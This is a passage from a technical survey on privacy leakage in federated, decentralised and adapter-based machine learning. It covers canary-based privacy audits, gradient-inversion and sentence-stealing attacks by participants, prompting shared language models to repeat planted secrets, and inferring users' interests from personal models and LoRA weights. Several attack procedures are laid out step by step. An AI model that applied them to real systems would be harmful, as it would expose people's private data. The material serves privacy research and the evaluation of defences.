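At every training step, their auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction, and it adds up these measurements. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and the distance between the curves gives the bound. This audit is stronger than one that reduces each canary to a yes or a no. In this experiment, more than two thirds of the gap between 3.3 and 8 came from the weakness of the original audit, so the proof overestimated leakage by much less than it had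 seemed to.

The bound relies on a simplified model of training in which the ordinary records have no effect in the canary's direction, although Agrawal and colleagues checked this by experiment. It also relies on the auditor seeing every noisy gradient. In federated learning, a participant who joins every round has roughly that view, but an outsider who gets only the finished model does not.

### Audits for federated training

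Federated training is hard to audit because each run can take days or weeks and the auditor cannot see the users' data. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) solve both problems in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* by planting canary participants instead of canary records. Each canary participant sends an update in a random direction, with the maximum length the clipping norm allows. In a model with millions of weights, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the canaries hardly disturb the real updates or one another.

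After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. For a canary that took no part in training, this cosine follows a bell curve around 0 with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. With 4.1 million weights, the cosine's typical size is 0.0005. The more the participating canaries' cosines differ from that distribution, the more the model has memorised, and the auditor converts the difference into an estimate of epsilon.

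They tested this on a next-word model with 4.1 million weights, trained on 341,000 users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, each of whom took part in one round. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The table also gives lower bounds with 95% confidence, calculated from the same cosines.

| Proven epsilon | Estimate, observer sees all rounds | Lower bound | Estimate, observer sees final model | Lower bound |
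|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 is above the proven limit of 300, which is possible because an estimate is not a bound. The lower bounds are safer but cannot exceed 6.24 here. Even if an attacker guesses perfectly, a test with 1,000 canaries can only show that the error rate is below about 0.2%, and $\ln(1/0.002)$ is about 6.2.

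Observers who see every round learn far more than those who see only the final model. The estimates also rose steeply when canaries took part two, four or eight times, which is a concern for a small group of hospitals that train together in every round. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound on the worst case. It measures how well one strong attack does, and a better attack on the final model could raise the estimate of 0.57.

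*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) tests user-level privacy in Private Evolution, a method that uses private data to guide the generation of synthetic examples. The auditor uses public samples to estimate the background created by other users and the added noise, then builds a canary user that stands out from it. Like a real user, the canary is in the pool of eligible users but takes part only with a certain probability, so if that probability is 10%, even a perfect detector catches little more than 10% of canaries.

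de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, attacked models from a 2025 NIST exercise instead of planting canaries. Four participants had trained networks to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants, and the attacker was a server in league with one of them. At $\varepsilon = 200$, an attack that combined seven weaker attacks still found leakage where LiRA failed. The final test had only 73 records, however, so one false accusation already meant a false-positive rate of more than 1%. An exercise of this size cannot measure performance at 0.1%, and many groups of institutions will have the same problem.

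### Predicting leakage from the weights alone

All these audits need extra training, planted data or known members. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (September 2026) tried to predict leakage from the finished weights alone. They used the spectrum of each weight matrix, which describes how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The stable rank summarises this spectrum as the sum of the squared stretching factors divided by the largest squared factor. Factors of 3 and 1 give $(9 + 1)/9 \approx 1.1$, which is close to 1 because one direction dominates, while factors of 3 and 3 give 2. According to the theory behind the measure, a higher stable rank leaves a network more spare capacity to memorise.

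One study trained 44 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records, and attacked each with LiRA using 64 shadow models. The rank correlation between stable rank and the attack's AUC was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert, compared with 0.68 and 0.54 for the usual warning sign, the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

Prediction was much worse for the most important score, members caught at 0.1% false positives. Its correlation with stable rank was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Volkert, the opposite direction from the AUC result. Another summary of the spectrum did better, at −0.55 and −0.41, but even combined with the performance gap it explained only 19% and 16% of the variation. The networks were small and simple, Preen and Smith did not test their predictions on new models, and none of the training was federated. For now, the method might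 help an organisation decide which of many models to attack first, but it cannot certify a model as safe and gives no information about individual users.

### What would change each side's mind

People who defend sharing averaged weights rely on reconstruction scores and detection rates from realistic training, with many participants, many local steps and little overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez's results support them, as do Andrew and colleagues' low leakage estimates for the final model. They should reconsider if a participant who sees only the shared models can still identify other users at a very low false-positive rate after everyone has taken many local steps.

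People who regard weights as personal data look at the worst case. As in the EDPB's test, one exact reconstruction or a few confident identifications matter more to them than any average, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't show them that a model is anonymous. They could accept that it is if strong user-level audits, with canaries that take part in training as often as the most active users, kept finding almost nothing. Low attack precision could also sway them, because an accusation that is wrong more than half the time identifies a person less clearly.

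Those who want a proven limit accept only upper bounds as evidence of safety. They use audits to catch mistakes, and would withdraw a system's guarantee if an audit found a lower bound above the proven epsilon. They would have reason to accept less noise if audits as strong as Agrawal and colleagues' stayed far below the proven values. For observers who see every training step, the lower bound of 6.7 is already close to the proven 8, so there is little reason to reduce the noise. For outsiders who see only the final model, a proof that covers their narrower view could justify a much smaller epsilon for the same noise.

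## Whether participants can recover each other's data from a shared average

A company controls who works on its server, but anyone who installs the app can become a participant. Every participant receives the shared model, no matter how well the system hides individual updates from the server. A participant can therefore search the model for traces of another's data without breaking the protocol.

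### Early attacks from inside the group

Researchers recognised this risk soon after the invention of federated averaging. In *Deep Models under the GAN* (2017), Briland Hitaj, Giuseppe Ateniese and Fernando Perez-Cruz used the shared model to guide an image generator. The generator makes an image, the shared model scores how strongly it resembles a chosen class, and the generator adjusts until the score is high. The result is a typical image from a class that only other participants have data for. This reveals little about anyone if the class is "handwritten 7", but it shows what a person looks like if the class is that person's face.

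In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019), Melis, Song and colleagues tried to infer properties of the training data, such as the age or gender of the people in the photos. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an attack works. The attacker collects some data with the property and some without it, calculates the gradient each set would produce in the shared model, and checks which gradient the observed update resembles.

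Neither attack recovers a particular photo or message. For several years, researchers studying that kind of recovery mostly assumed the attacker was the server.

### Removing one's own part

Ana's subtraction of one shared model from the next gives her the average gradient $G$ of everyone in the round, including herself. If $c$ participants took part with equal weight and her own gradient was $g$, the average of the others is

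$$R = \frac{cG - g}{c - 1}.$$

This is the calculation that gave Ana the average gradient over Ben and Chloe's data in the message model, here with equal weights. It removes Ana's part exactly, but it cannot separate the other participants. Each of them makes up 1/3 of $R$ in a group of four and 1/6,499 in a group of 6,500.

### Images from two successive rounds

Wilson and colleagues leave the attacker's own contribution in the average. Their honest-but-curious attacker treats all participants as one large participant holding everybody's images, then searches for images that would produce the observed change in the model if it were trained on them. The attacker needs the total number of images, but not the number of participants or how many images each has. If it guesses the total or the learning rate wrongly, its own images are reconstructed poorly, so it knows to try another guess.

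In the main tests, between two and eight participants each trained a network for three steps on 16 photos from ImageNet. The attack produced recognisable photos from every group, but their quality fell as the group grew. With 16 participants, some photos were still clear and others were distorted beyond recognition.

The raw results were only 32 pixels wide, while the originals were 128, so Wilson and colleagues enhanced them with image generators. One generator sharpens the raw image and removes noise, which improved a standard score of visual similarity by 20–30%. Another starts from a random picture of the right class and changes it to resemble the raw image until the attacker, judging by eye, stops it. The second method gives sharper pictures, but some of their detail comes from the generator rather than anyone's data.

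Pretending that the group is one participant introduces an error, because real participants' models drift apart as they train. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the error is proportional to

$$\eta^2\,\tau(\tau-1)\,\frac{K-1}{N},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ the number of local steps, $K$ the number of participants and $N$ the total number of images. With one local step the error is zero, and with eight steps it is about nine times as large as with three. Reconstructions did get worse with more steps when the group was large.

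However, extra local training steps did not hinder an idealised attacker who knew which image labels belonged to which participant. So in these tests, local training protected participants' data mainly because attackers did not know which participant held which labels. A hospital might be able to guess some of this, since it may know which diseases each of its partners treats.

The tests also made the attack easier by using a network with random starting weights and having each participant repeat its three steps on the same 16 images. A hospital with thousands of scans would take many steps on different images.

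### Participants who send manipulated updates

Reconstruction works best on a model that has learned little, so a malicious participant could try to keep it that way. Yue and colleagues tested this with ten participants, one of them malicious, and a trustworthy server. Each participant took five local steps on batches of 100 images of handwritten digits or clothes. The attacker sent the server harmful updates, such as its own gradient with the sign reversed, which pushes the model away from what it should learn.

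Sign reversal cut the model's accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%, and the attacker's reconstructions had lower error than those of a participant who only listened. The other participants could notice a drop this large, though they might not suspect an attempt to read their data.

Robust aggregation, a defence in which the server discards or gives less weight to updates that look suspicious, can make participants' data easier to recover. The Krum rule, for example, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The shared model then changes by one person's update, which every participant can calculate by subtracting the old model from the new one. In Yue and colleagues' tests, robust rules made it easier for a participant who only observed to reconstruct others' data, because the rules left fewer people in the average and slowed down training.

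Noise that participants added to their own updates also seemed to backfire during the first 20 rounds, when more noise went with lower reconstruction error, apparently because the noise held back training. This is hard to reconcile with the proven limit on leakage, which was as low as $\varepsilon = 1.2$ at the highest noise level. A limit that strict lets an attacker learn little about any one image, so the attacker may instead have become better at guessing what a typical image looks like.

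Yue and colleagues report a typical pixel error of 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothes in the first round. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a plain grey image would have an error nearly as low, about 0.31 for digits and 0.35 for clothes. The experiments are better evidence that defences can interact badly than that this attacker recovers private images.

In *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attackers manipulate the model more precisely. They wait until it is nearly trained, when most images produce very small gradients, and then train it to fail on one class. When an honest participant next trains on an image of that class, the model's error is very large, and so is the image's gradient. If 319 images have gradients of length 0.01 and one has a gradient of length 10, the 319 add up to at most 3.19,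 so the total mostly reflects the one image. The attackers then search for an image whose gradient fits that total.

With ten participants and batches of 32 small colour photos, the recovered examples had a structural similarity to the originals of between 0.22 and 0.47, while three older attacks scored below 0.01. The attackers mixed their harmful updates with honest ones, and the attack succeeded against all four robust aggregation rules Wei and colleagues tried. The model's accuracy on new images was 69.8% without an attack and between 62.0% and 70.8% with one, depending on how much the attackers knew about the data, so this attack would be much harder to notice than Yue and colleagues' sign reversal.

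The attack shows that a well-trained model does not protect people from malicious participants, although it usually protects them from passive ones. But the attackers had to control about 20% of the group in most tests, and 7.5% at the lowest. They recover only images of the class they chose, and similar images in the same round blend together. The quality of the recovered images also fell as batches and groups grew, in tests with up to 50 participants.

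### Making a language model repeat a secret

A participant may also be able to recover data by prompting a shared language model, since a model that has memorised a phone number may repeat it when given the words that came before it. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues observe in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* that a shared model retains a participant's unusual text best just after that person has taken part, and then gradually loses it. A participant who keeps old versions of the shared model can therefore extract more than someone who has only the final one.

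The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker finds the rounds in which someone trained on sensitive text. Fine-tuning on things like card numbers changes a few of the last layers much more than ordinary English does. The attacker fine-tunes two models of its own, one with invented secrets and one without, and checks which of them each saved model resembles.
2. In the saved models from those rounds, the attacker exaggerates the changes in these layers, which strengthens the memory of the unusual text and leaves ordinary language almost unaffected.
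3. The attacker types the opening of a likely sentence, such as "Your verification code is", and collects the model's three most probable continuations.

Rashid and colleagues simulated 100 participants, 20 of whom took part in each of 700 rounds. They planted 200 invented phone numbers, card numbers and addresses in some participants' data. With Google's open language model Gemma-2b, a lone, passive participant recovered 125 of the 200. A participant who also sent manipulated updates recovered 137. The most successful attack recovered 142, or 71%, but it required the server to reveal when the victims took part and to hand over their individual models.

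A full card number is too long to guess by chance, so every exact match is a leak. However, the attacker had to know the words before each secret, which is a reasonable assumption for automatic messages and bank alerts but much less so for private conversation.

They also tested defences on real emails from the energy company Enron, in which they had identified 125 sensitive passages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

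| Defence | Passages recovered, of 125 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Encryption that hides individual updates from the server | 64 | 67.3 |
| Automatic removal of sensitive words before training | 41 | 55.3 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 46 | 74.8 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 29 | 87.7 |

Hiding updates from the server barely helped, since the attacker reads the shared model. Differential privacy helped more, but the attacker still recovered 29 passages at $\varepsilon = 2$, which is a lot for a guarantee that strong. One likely reason is that the guarantee covered single training records, so it was weaker for secrets that appeared in several, and more than half of the sensitive passages occurred at least twice in the emails.

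### Subtracting recovered sentences to expose others

The attacks so far recover blurred images, need accomplices or require knowing how a secret begins. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) describes an honest-but-curious participant who recovers whole sentences word for word from a single round.

Earlier attacks on text, such as DAGER, fail once the batch contains about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token. An average over several people soon exceeds that limit. Shrikanth and colleagues overcome it by first recovering the easiest sentences and then removing them from the average.

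Suppose the average contains two sentences, "the train left" and "the clinic called". Both contain "the", so the gradient for that word mixes the two. If the mixture is $(5, 1)$, the attacker cannot tell how much of it came from each sentence. But if the attacker has already recovered "the train left", it can calculate that this sentence contributes $(2, 2)$. The remainder, $(3, -1)$, comes from "the clinic called".

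The attack starts from $R$, the average of the other participants' gradients, and works as follows:

1. The attacker lists the words in use. As with a single user's update, the non-zero rows of the embedding table reveal them. In the default test this found 866 of 921 different tokens, with no false ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these words, one word at a time. The gradient for each word in the output layer contains a trace of the model's internal state just before that word. The attacker runs each partial sentence through the model and prefers the next word whose trace matches, with a small bonus for fluent English.
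3. It checks each candidate. If the sentence was in the training data, its gradient must be present in $R$ at the same strength for every word. The attacker estimates the strength separately for each word and accepts the sentence only if at least three words agree, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences from $R$ and returns to the first step, until a pass finds nothing new.

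The check in step 3 makes the subtraction safe, because subtracting a sentence that was never there would add errors to everything that follows.

In the default test, four participants contributed 32 film-review sentences each, and the model was Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 in seven more, and accepted no false ones. Without the traces in the output layer, the attack recovered nothing.

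Shrikanth and colleagues also used Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, and tested emails and medical texts as well as film reviews. On averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, they recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly. Three earlier attacks recovered none in any test. The sentences from the Enron emails included home addresses, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment. Smaller attacks took about a minute on one data-centre graphics card, and those with four times as many tokens took 11 to 19 minutes.

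### Where the sentence attack fails

Adding random noise to the gradients reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero at every noise level tested. Clipping alone had no effect, probably because it only rescales a gradient and step 3 allows for any scale. The noise result does not by itself show that the data is safe. The attack accepts a sentence only if its numbers match almost exactly, so small errors defeat it. A more tolerant version might cope with noise, as TIGER did where DAGER failed, and only a proven limit on recovery would rule that out.

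The attack works fully only on models with a parallel-residual design, such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which the two halves of each layer, attention and a small network called the MLP, read the same input. In the first layer, the MLP's input then depends only on the current word, so the attacker can calculate the MLP's response to every word in the vocabulary and separate the gradient word by word. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the output of attention, which already mixes in the neighbouring words. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences from GPT-2, of which 38 were right, but it found none with eight participants and 64 sentences each. It recovered 7 of 32 short sentences from Mistral-7B, which also runs the two halves in sequence.

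GPT-2 also uses one table for both input and output words, which hides the list of words in use. Shrikanth and colleagues note that small models for phones usually share one table in this way, so the models most likely to train on people's devices are among the harder to attack.

Recovery also falls towards zero as the average covers more tokens. The table shows results for Pythia-160M on film reviews and gives the number of tokens as a multiple of the hidden dimension.

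| Participants | Sentences each | Tokens per sentence | Tokens ÷ hidden dimension | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.3 | At least 90.6% |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 2.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 43.2% |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 10.7 | 8.2% |

Recovery depends more on the total amount of text than on the number of participants. Four participants with 128 short sentences each gave a recovery rate of 40.8%, almost the same as 64 participants with eight each. Recovery declines as the text grows partly because the attacker can separate the words only while there are fewer different words than neurons in the MLP.

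Longer texts are also harder to recover. With four participants and eight emails each, the attack recovered every text of up to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct, and at 96 tokens, which is much shorter than a doctor's letter, only 66.7% were. The 100% precision that Shrikanth and colleagues report in their abstract therefore holds for short texts.

The attack's success also depends on how the server applies updates. It recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, a common alternative to plain averaging. FedAdam's first step changes every weight by nearly the same amount, which erases most differences in size between gradients. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work. Recovery was the same for 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. This is surprising for a method built on exact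 gradients and is worth testing with long local training.

### Phones and hospitals

The five studies tested groups of these sizes:

| Study | People in each average | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 2 to 16 | Two successive models, early in training |
| Yue and colleagues | 10 | Successive models, and permission to send bad updates |
| Wei and colleagues | 10 to 50 | Control of 7.5–20% of participants |
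| Rashid and colleagues | 20, from a pool of 100 | Models from many rounds, and the words before each secret |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | 4 to 64 | Two successive models, and a suitable architecture |

Each training round for Google's keyboard models averages contributions from at least 6,500 phones, about a hundred times the largest group in the table. If each phone contributed a single 16-token sentence, the average would cover 104,000 tokens, 135 times the hidden dimension of Pythia-160M. The sentence attack's success had already fallen to 8% at 10.7 times the hidden dimension. Rashid and colleagues' attack needs the model to memorise one person's secret, but each phone has 1/325 of the influence a participant had in their simulation.

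An attacker would also have trouble getting the models. A phone in the keyboard system waits at least a day between rounds, so it never receives two successive models. Someone with many phones could collect them, but Wei and colleagues' attack would need 7.5% of the phones in each round. Since the system takes whichever phones are available, the attacker would have to control roughly 7.5% of the whole population, or about 316,000 phones for the Spanish model. Google's models are also trained with clipping and noise, which put a proven limit on privacy leakage.

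These are reasons to expect little leakage between phone users, but none of these studies tested a group of that size. A direct test would train a language model on realistic messages from several thousand simulated users per round, with unique sentences planted in a few users' messages. The attacker would receive only the shared models that a few hundred phones could collect, and researchers would count how many planted sentences the attacker recovers with and without added noise. Andrew and colleagues' audit with planted participants was close to this test, but they designed the planted updates to be easy to detect, so their result does not show that anyone could recover an ordinary message.

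Hospital groups are much more like the experiments. With five hospitals, $R$ averages only the other four, and each hospital may collect every shared model. The hospitals also train on the same patients' records over many rounds, which gives an attacker repeated chances to recover them. Most of these attacks use one round at a time, so they don't benefit from this repetition.

Hospitals differ from the experiments mainly in how much data each one holds. A participant with several thousand scans or long clinical notes takes many training steps between rounds, and the evidence on images and text suggests that more data makes exact recovery harder. If a hospital trained on only a few dozen new cases per round, as a group studying a rare disease might, it would lose most of this protection.

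To settle whether hospitals can recover each other's data, researchers could give three to ten simulated institutions several thousand real, de-identified records each and train a current model with full passes over the local data. One institution would act as the attacker, keeping every shared model, subtracting its own contribution and combining the evidence from all rounds. The researchers would need to report how many patients it recovers exactly and how many it identifies as members of the training data at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with an attacker who has the same background knowledge but no shared models. Repeating the test with noise that protects each patient would show how much accuracy a group of this size would lose in exchange for a proven limit on leakage.

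## Whether personal models reveal their users' behaviour

Phone users probably learn little about one another from a shared model, because it averages thousands of contributions. Personalised and decentralised designs often skip this averaging. In gossip learning, one user receives another's whole model soon after it has trained on that person's data. In designs where users draw on a shared pool of adapter pieces, a user may run weights trained only on one other person's data.

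A personal model can reveal its user's habits even if nobody can reconstruct a single record from it. A personal film recommender gives high scores to films that suit its user, including films the user has never seen, and anyone who has the model can see those scores. Measures against overfitting reduce membership inference, but they can't remove this leak, because a recommender has to reflect its user's taste to be useful.

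### Finding people who share an interest

Belal and colleagues built their Community Inference Attack on this observation. The attacker is honest-but-curious and receives individual users' models during training. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker writes a list of items that represent an interest, such as the clinics in a city. Catalogues of items are usually public.
2. For each model received, the attacker calculates the average score that the model gives to the items on the list.
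3. The attacker ranks the users by this average and picks the top $K$.

Suppose the list has three clinics. Ana's model scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Chloe's 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and Ben's 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so Ana is the most likely of the three to visit clinics, though the attacker doesn't know which ones. The attacker compares the users' models with each other, so they don't need to train shadow models.

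Models from different stages of training are hard to compare because a later model may score everything better. The attacker therefore scores a running average of each user's models, $v_t = 0.99\,v_{t-1} + 0.01\,\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the latest model. After 50 further models, the first still has a weight of about 60% in the average. This helps the attacker because models tend to leak most early in training.

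Belal and colleagues tested the attack on two standard recommender designs, GMF and PRME, using film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and the places that 1,083 Foursquare users and 718 Gowalla users visited in New York. They took each user's history in turn as the attacker's list. Accuracy was the share the attacker found of the 50 users whose histories overlapped most with that list.

| Data and model | Guessing at random | Server in federated learning | One user in gossip learning |
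|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GMF | 5.3% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Foursquare, GMF | 4.6% | 44.9% | 7.1% |
| Foursquare, PRME | 4.6% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Gowalla, GMF | 7.0% | 57.3% | 11.0% |
| Gowalla, PRME | 7.0% | 32.0% | 5.8% |

The guessing rates in the first column are 50 divided by the number of users. Belal and colleagues report lower rates for Foursquare (3.6%) and Gowalla (5%), which make the attack look stronger. In the last row, a lone user in gossip learning did slightly worse than the table's guessing rate. The accuracies come from the best training round, which a real attacker could not identify.

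The server's results are still high, and one example shows the possible harm. Using a list of health-related places, the server picked out three Foursquare users who made at least 68% of their daily visits to such places, compared with 6.7% for users overall. With a more detailed list, it estimated fairly accurately which hospital they went to.

Ordinary membership inference was worse at finding users whose tastes match a list of items, because it is harder to tell whether someone watched a particular film than whether they would like it. Belal and colleagues counted how many items on the list each user's model seemed to have trained on. This method found at most 36% of the right MovieLens users, compared with 57% for their own attack.

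Secure aggregation would stop the server from seeing individual models, but Belal and colleagues point out that it is hard to combine with personalisation, which often needs access to those models.

### When every neighbour can be the attacker

Any user in gossip learning can run this attack without a special position. In Belal and colleagues' tests, a single user was a weak attacker, partly because each person sends models to only three others at a time, although those three change during training. On average, a lone attacker received models from at most 81% of the people it was looking for, and those models came from different stages of training.

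Attackers are more accurate when they collude. On MovieLens, attackers who controlled 5% of the users reached 24.8% accuracy, those with 10% reached 31% and those with 20% reached 45%. Without the running average, accuracy for attackers with 20% of the users fell to 17.6%. Twenty per cent of MovieLens users is about 189 accounts. Recruiting that many real people would be hard, but one person might be able to create that many accounts in an open network where accounts are free.

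Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2023) argued in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that decentralised learning has no security advantage over federated learning. They showed that any user can try to recover other users' data through attacks that otherwise only a server could attempt, such as gradient inversion. They concluded that private configurations would need every user to be connected to every other, which defeats the purpose of a sparse network.

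*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that a user can even recover private values from people who never send them anything. Each exchange is a weighted average, so every message gives the attacker another linear equation. Suppose that Ana is connected only to Ben, and Ben is also connected to Chloe. Ana holds 4, Ben 7 and Chloe 1. Chloe first receives Ben's 7. Ben then averages all three numbers and sends her the result, 4. The three numbers must add up to 12, so Chloe subtracts 7 and 1 and gets Ana's 4.

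Training complicates this because everyone's model changes between exchanges, but El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet extended the method to handle those changes. In their experiments on real networks, one or a few attackers could often reconstruct many users' data.

Secure aggregation would hide each neighbour's model inside a sum, but Yu and colleagues later showed that colluders who pool their sums can sometimes undo this.

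### Estimating a user's own best model

Someone who sees Ana's individual updates over several rounds can estimate the model that would fit her data best, even if she never sends it. For a model with a squared-error loss, the gradient changes linearly with the weight and is zero at the best weight. In the message model, Ana's gradient was 1 when the shared weight was 2, and in the next round it is 1.175 at a weight of 2.175. It rises by 1 for each unit of weight, so it reaches zero at a weight of 1, which means Ana sends about one message per hour.

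An attacker needs about $d + 1$ such observations to reconstruct a linear model with $d$ weights. Neural networks are nonlinear, so an attacker can only approximate the best model. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and Their Uses* (Driouich, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks of this kind by an attacker who listens to the messages between one participant and the server.

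They then used the estimated model for attribute inference, working out one unknown fact about a person from facts the attacker already has. Suppose a clinic's own best model predicts a patient's monthly medicine costs as €20, plus €30 for smokers. An attacker who knows that a patient spends €48 can compare this with the predictions for a smoker (€50) and a non-smoker (€20) and conclude that the patient probably smokes. A model averaged over many clinics would reflect this local pattern less accurately. Driouich, Xu and colleagues found that their attack outperformed earlier ones by the widest margin when participants' data differed most, which is also when people have the strongest reason to want personal models.

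This kind of inference depends on a good estimate. Belal and colleagues found 62% of one community's members by comparing models, but 40% by training a classifier to recognise members from their gradients. The classifier had learned from models that the attacker trained alone, and their gradients were probably a poor match for those in real federated training.

### What an adapter reveals by itself

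Users often share adapters rather than whole models. Adapters trained on the same base model differ only because of their training data and settings, so an observer can compare them directly, even though an adapter makes no predictions without the base model.

An observer can infer the size of a model's training set from its weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) tested this on adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people often adapt to their own photos. An adapter trained on fewer images tends to have larger weights, probably because it overfits faster. The method summarises each layer by its singular values, the same stretching factors that Preen and Smith used to predict leakage. It matches each layer to the most similar one among adapters whose training-set sizes are known, then estimates the size by a vote across layers.

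| Possible numbers of images | Average error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 0.36 images | 69.3% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 1.48 images | 86.1% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 41.8 images | 91.9% |

An attacker learns little about a person from the number of training photos, but can use it to decide when to stop reconstructing the photos. The results depend on the attacker having trained comparable adapters, and the method only chose among the sizes in each row.

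An adapter's weights also contain information about the content of its training data. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) predicted attributes of this data from the weights, without running the model. Different pairs of an adapter's two thin matrices can give the same update, because only their product matters. In the smallest case, where each matrix is a single number, $2 \times 3$ and $1 \times 6$ give the same update. Han and colleagues therefore convert every adapter to a standard form before training a classifier on it.

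For image adapters trained on photos of celebrities, the classifier predicted facial attributes with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.74 for the traits of birds and 0.61 for the emotions in text. The same representation could also find adapters trained for similar tasks, with an average ranking score of 65.7 out of 100, while comparing the raw weights scored 35.7. The representation's ranking score was 99.1 for science questions and 25.0 for maths problems. Han and colleagues wanted to help people search large collections of adapters and did not present this as an attack, but an attacker with a labelled collection of adapters for the same base model could use the same method.

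### Reading the subject from the answers

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tested a hypothesis recorded in advance, that a model's weights reveal more than its answers do. This is plausible because the weights produce the answers. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small language model on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. A classifier then had to identify the domain of an adapter whose dataset it had never seen.

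| What the classifier sees | Correct domain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 41.7% | 19–64% |
| The model's internal activations | 61.1% | 42–81% |
| The model's answers | 63.9% | 42–86% |

Guessing would score 20%, and the ranges account for Rane having trained two adapters on each dataset. Contrary to the hypothesis, the answers and activations were more informative than the weights, and the result for weights is not clearly better than guessing. Rane thinks the summary of the weights was probably too crude, since it kept the size of each update but discarded its direction. Han and colleagues' classifier keeps the directions, which supports this explanation.

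The classifier recognised 6 of the 8 medical adapters using only the text of answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." It did not need the model's probabilities. Withholding the adapter file would therefore do little to protect a user if other people can still prompt the adapted model.

Rane also tested whether a classifier could tell which of the 18 datasets an adapter was trained on, after seeing other adapters trained on the same datasets. Its accuracy was 100% using the weights or the activations and 94% using the answers. When Rane added a third adapter for each dataset, trained on a newly drawn sample, accuracy was at least 98% at every level of access. If a person's messages behave like a dataset, an observer could recognise two adapters as the same person's even if they were trained on different messages. The experiment doesn't establish this, because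 its datasets were public collections on very different subjects, and two ordinary users of a chat app would be much harder to tell apart.

### Records and sentences behind an adapter

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that earlier membership inference attacks on adapters neglected a useful source of information, the base model. Some researchers had concluded that adapters resist these attacks because they change so few weights. But an adapter needs its base model, so an attacker can usually download both, score a text with each and take the difference. If training lowers the loss on a text from 3.0 to 2.0, while the loss on similar texts drops only to 2.6, the first text was probably in the training set.

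Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, an open language model with seven billion weights, on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. The best attacks reached AUCs of 0.765 on the news articles, 0.721 on the conversations and 0.775 on the medical questions. Without a comparison with the base model, the best AUC on the medical questions was 0.689. These models were trained for only three passes over the data, to avoid overfitting. After ten passes, the AUC came close to 1.

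These scores are moderate, and the attacker needs the exact text to test. But a personal adapter may be trained on hundreds of one person's messages, so weak evidence about each message can add up.

Ran and colleagues tested four defences:

- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off part of the adapter in each training step, lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95% and hardly changed the model's quality.
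- **Weight decay**, which penalises large weights, had no effect.
- **Leaving out two vulnerable types of layer** lowered the AUCs to between 0.62 and 0.65. Quality fell noticeably only on the medical questions.
- **Differential privacy** brought the AUCs down to about 0.5 even at $\varepsilon = 10$. But the loss on new news articles rose from 1.098 to 1.223, and training took between 7 and 31 times as long.

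Dropout and leaving out vulnerable layers are cheap, but both lower the score of known attacks without limiting what a better attack could do.

Reconstructing text from an adapter's gradients is harder for a passive attacker. The DAGER attack works only if the number of tokens in the batch is no greater than the adapter's rank, $r$, which is usually between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids this limit by assuming a malicious server that tampers with both the base model and the adapter before users download them.

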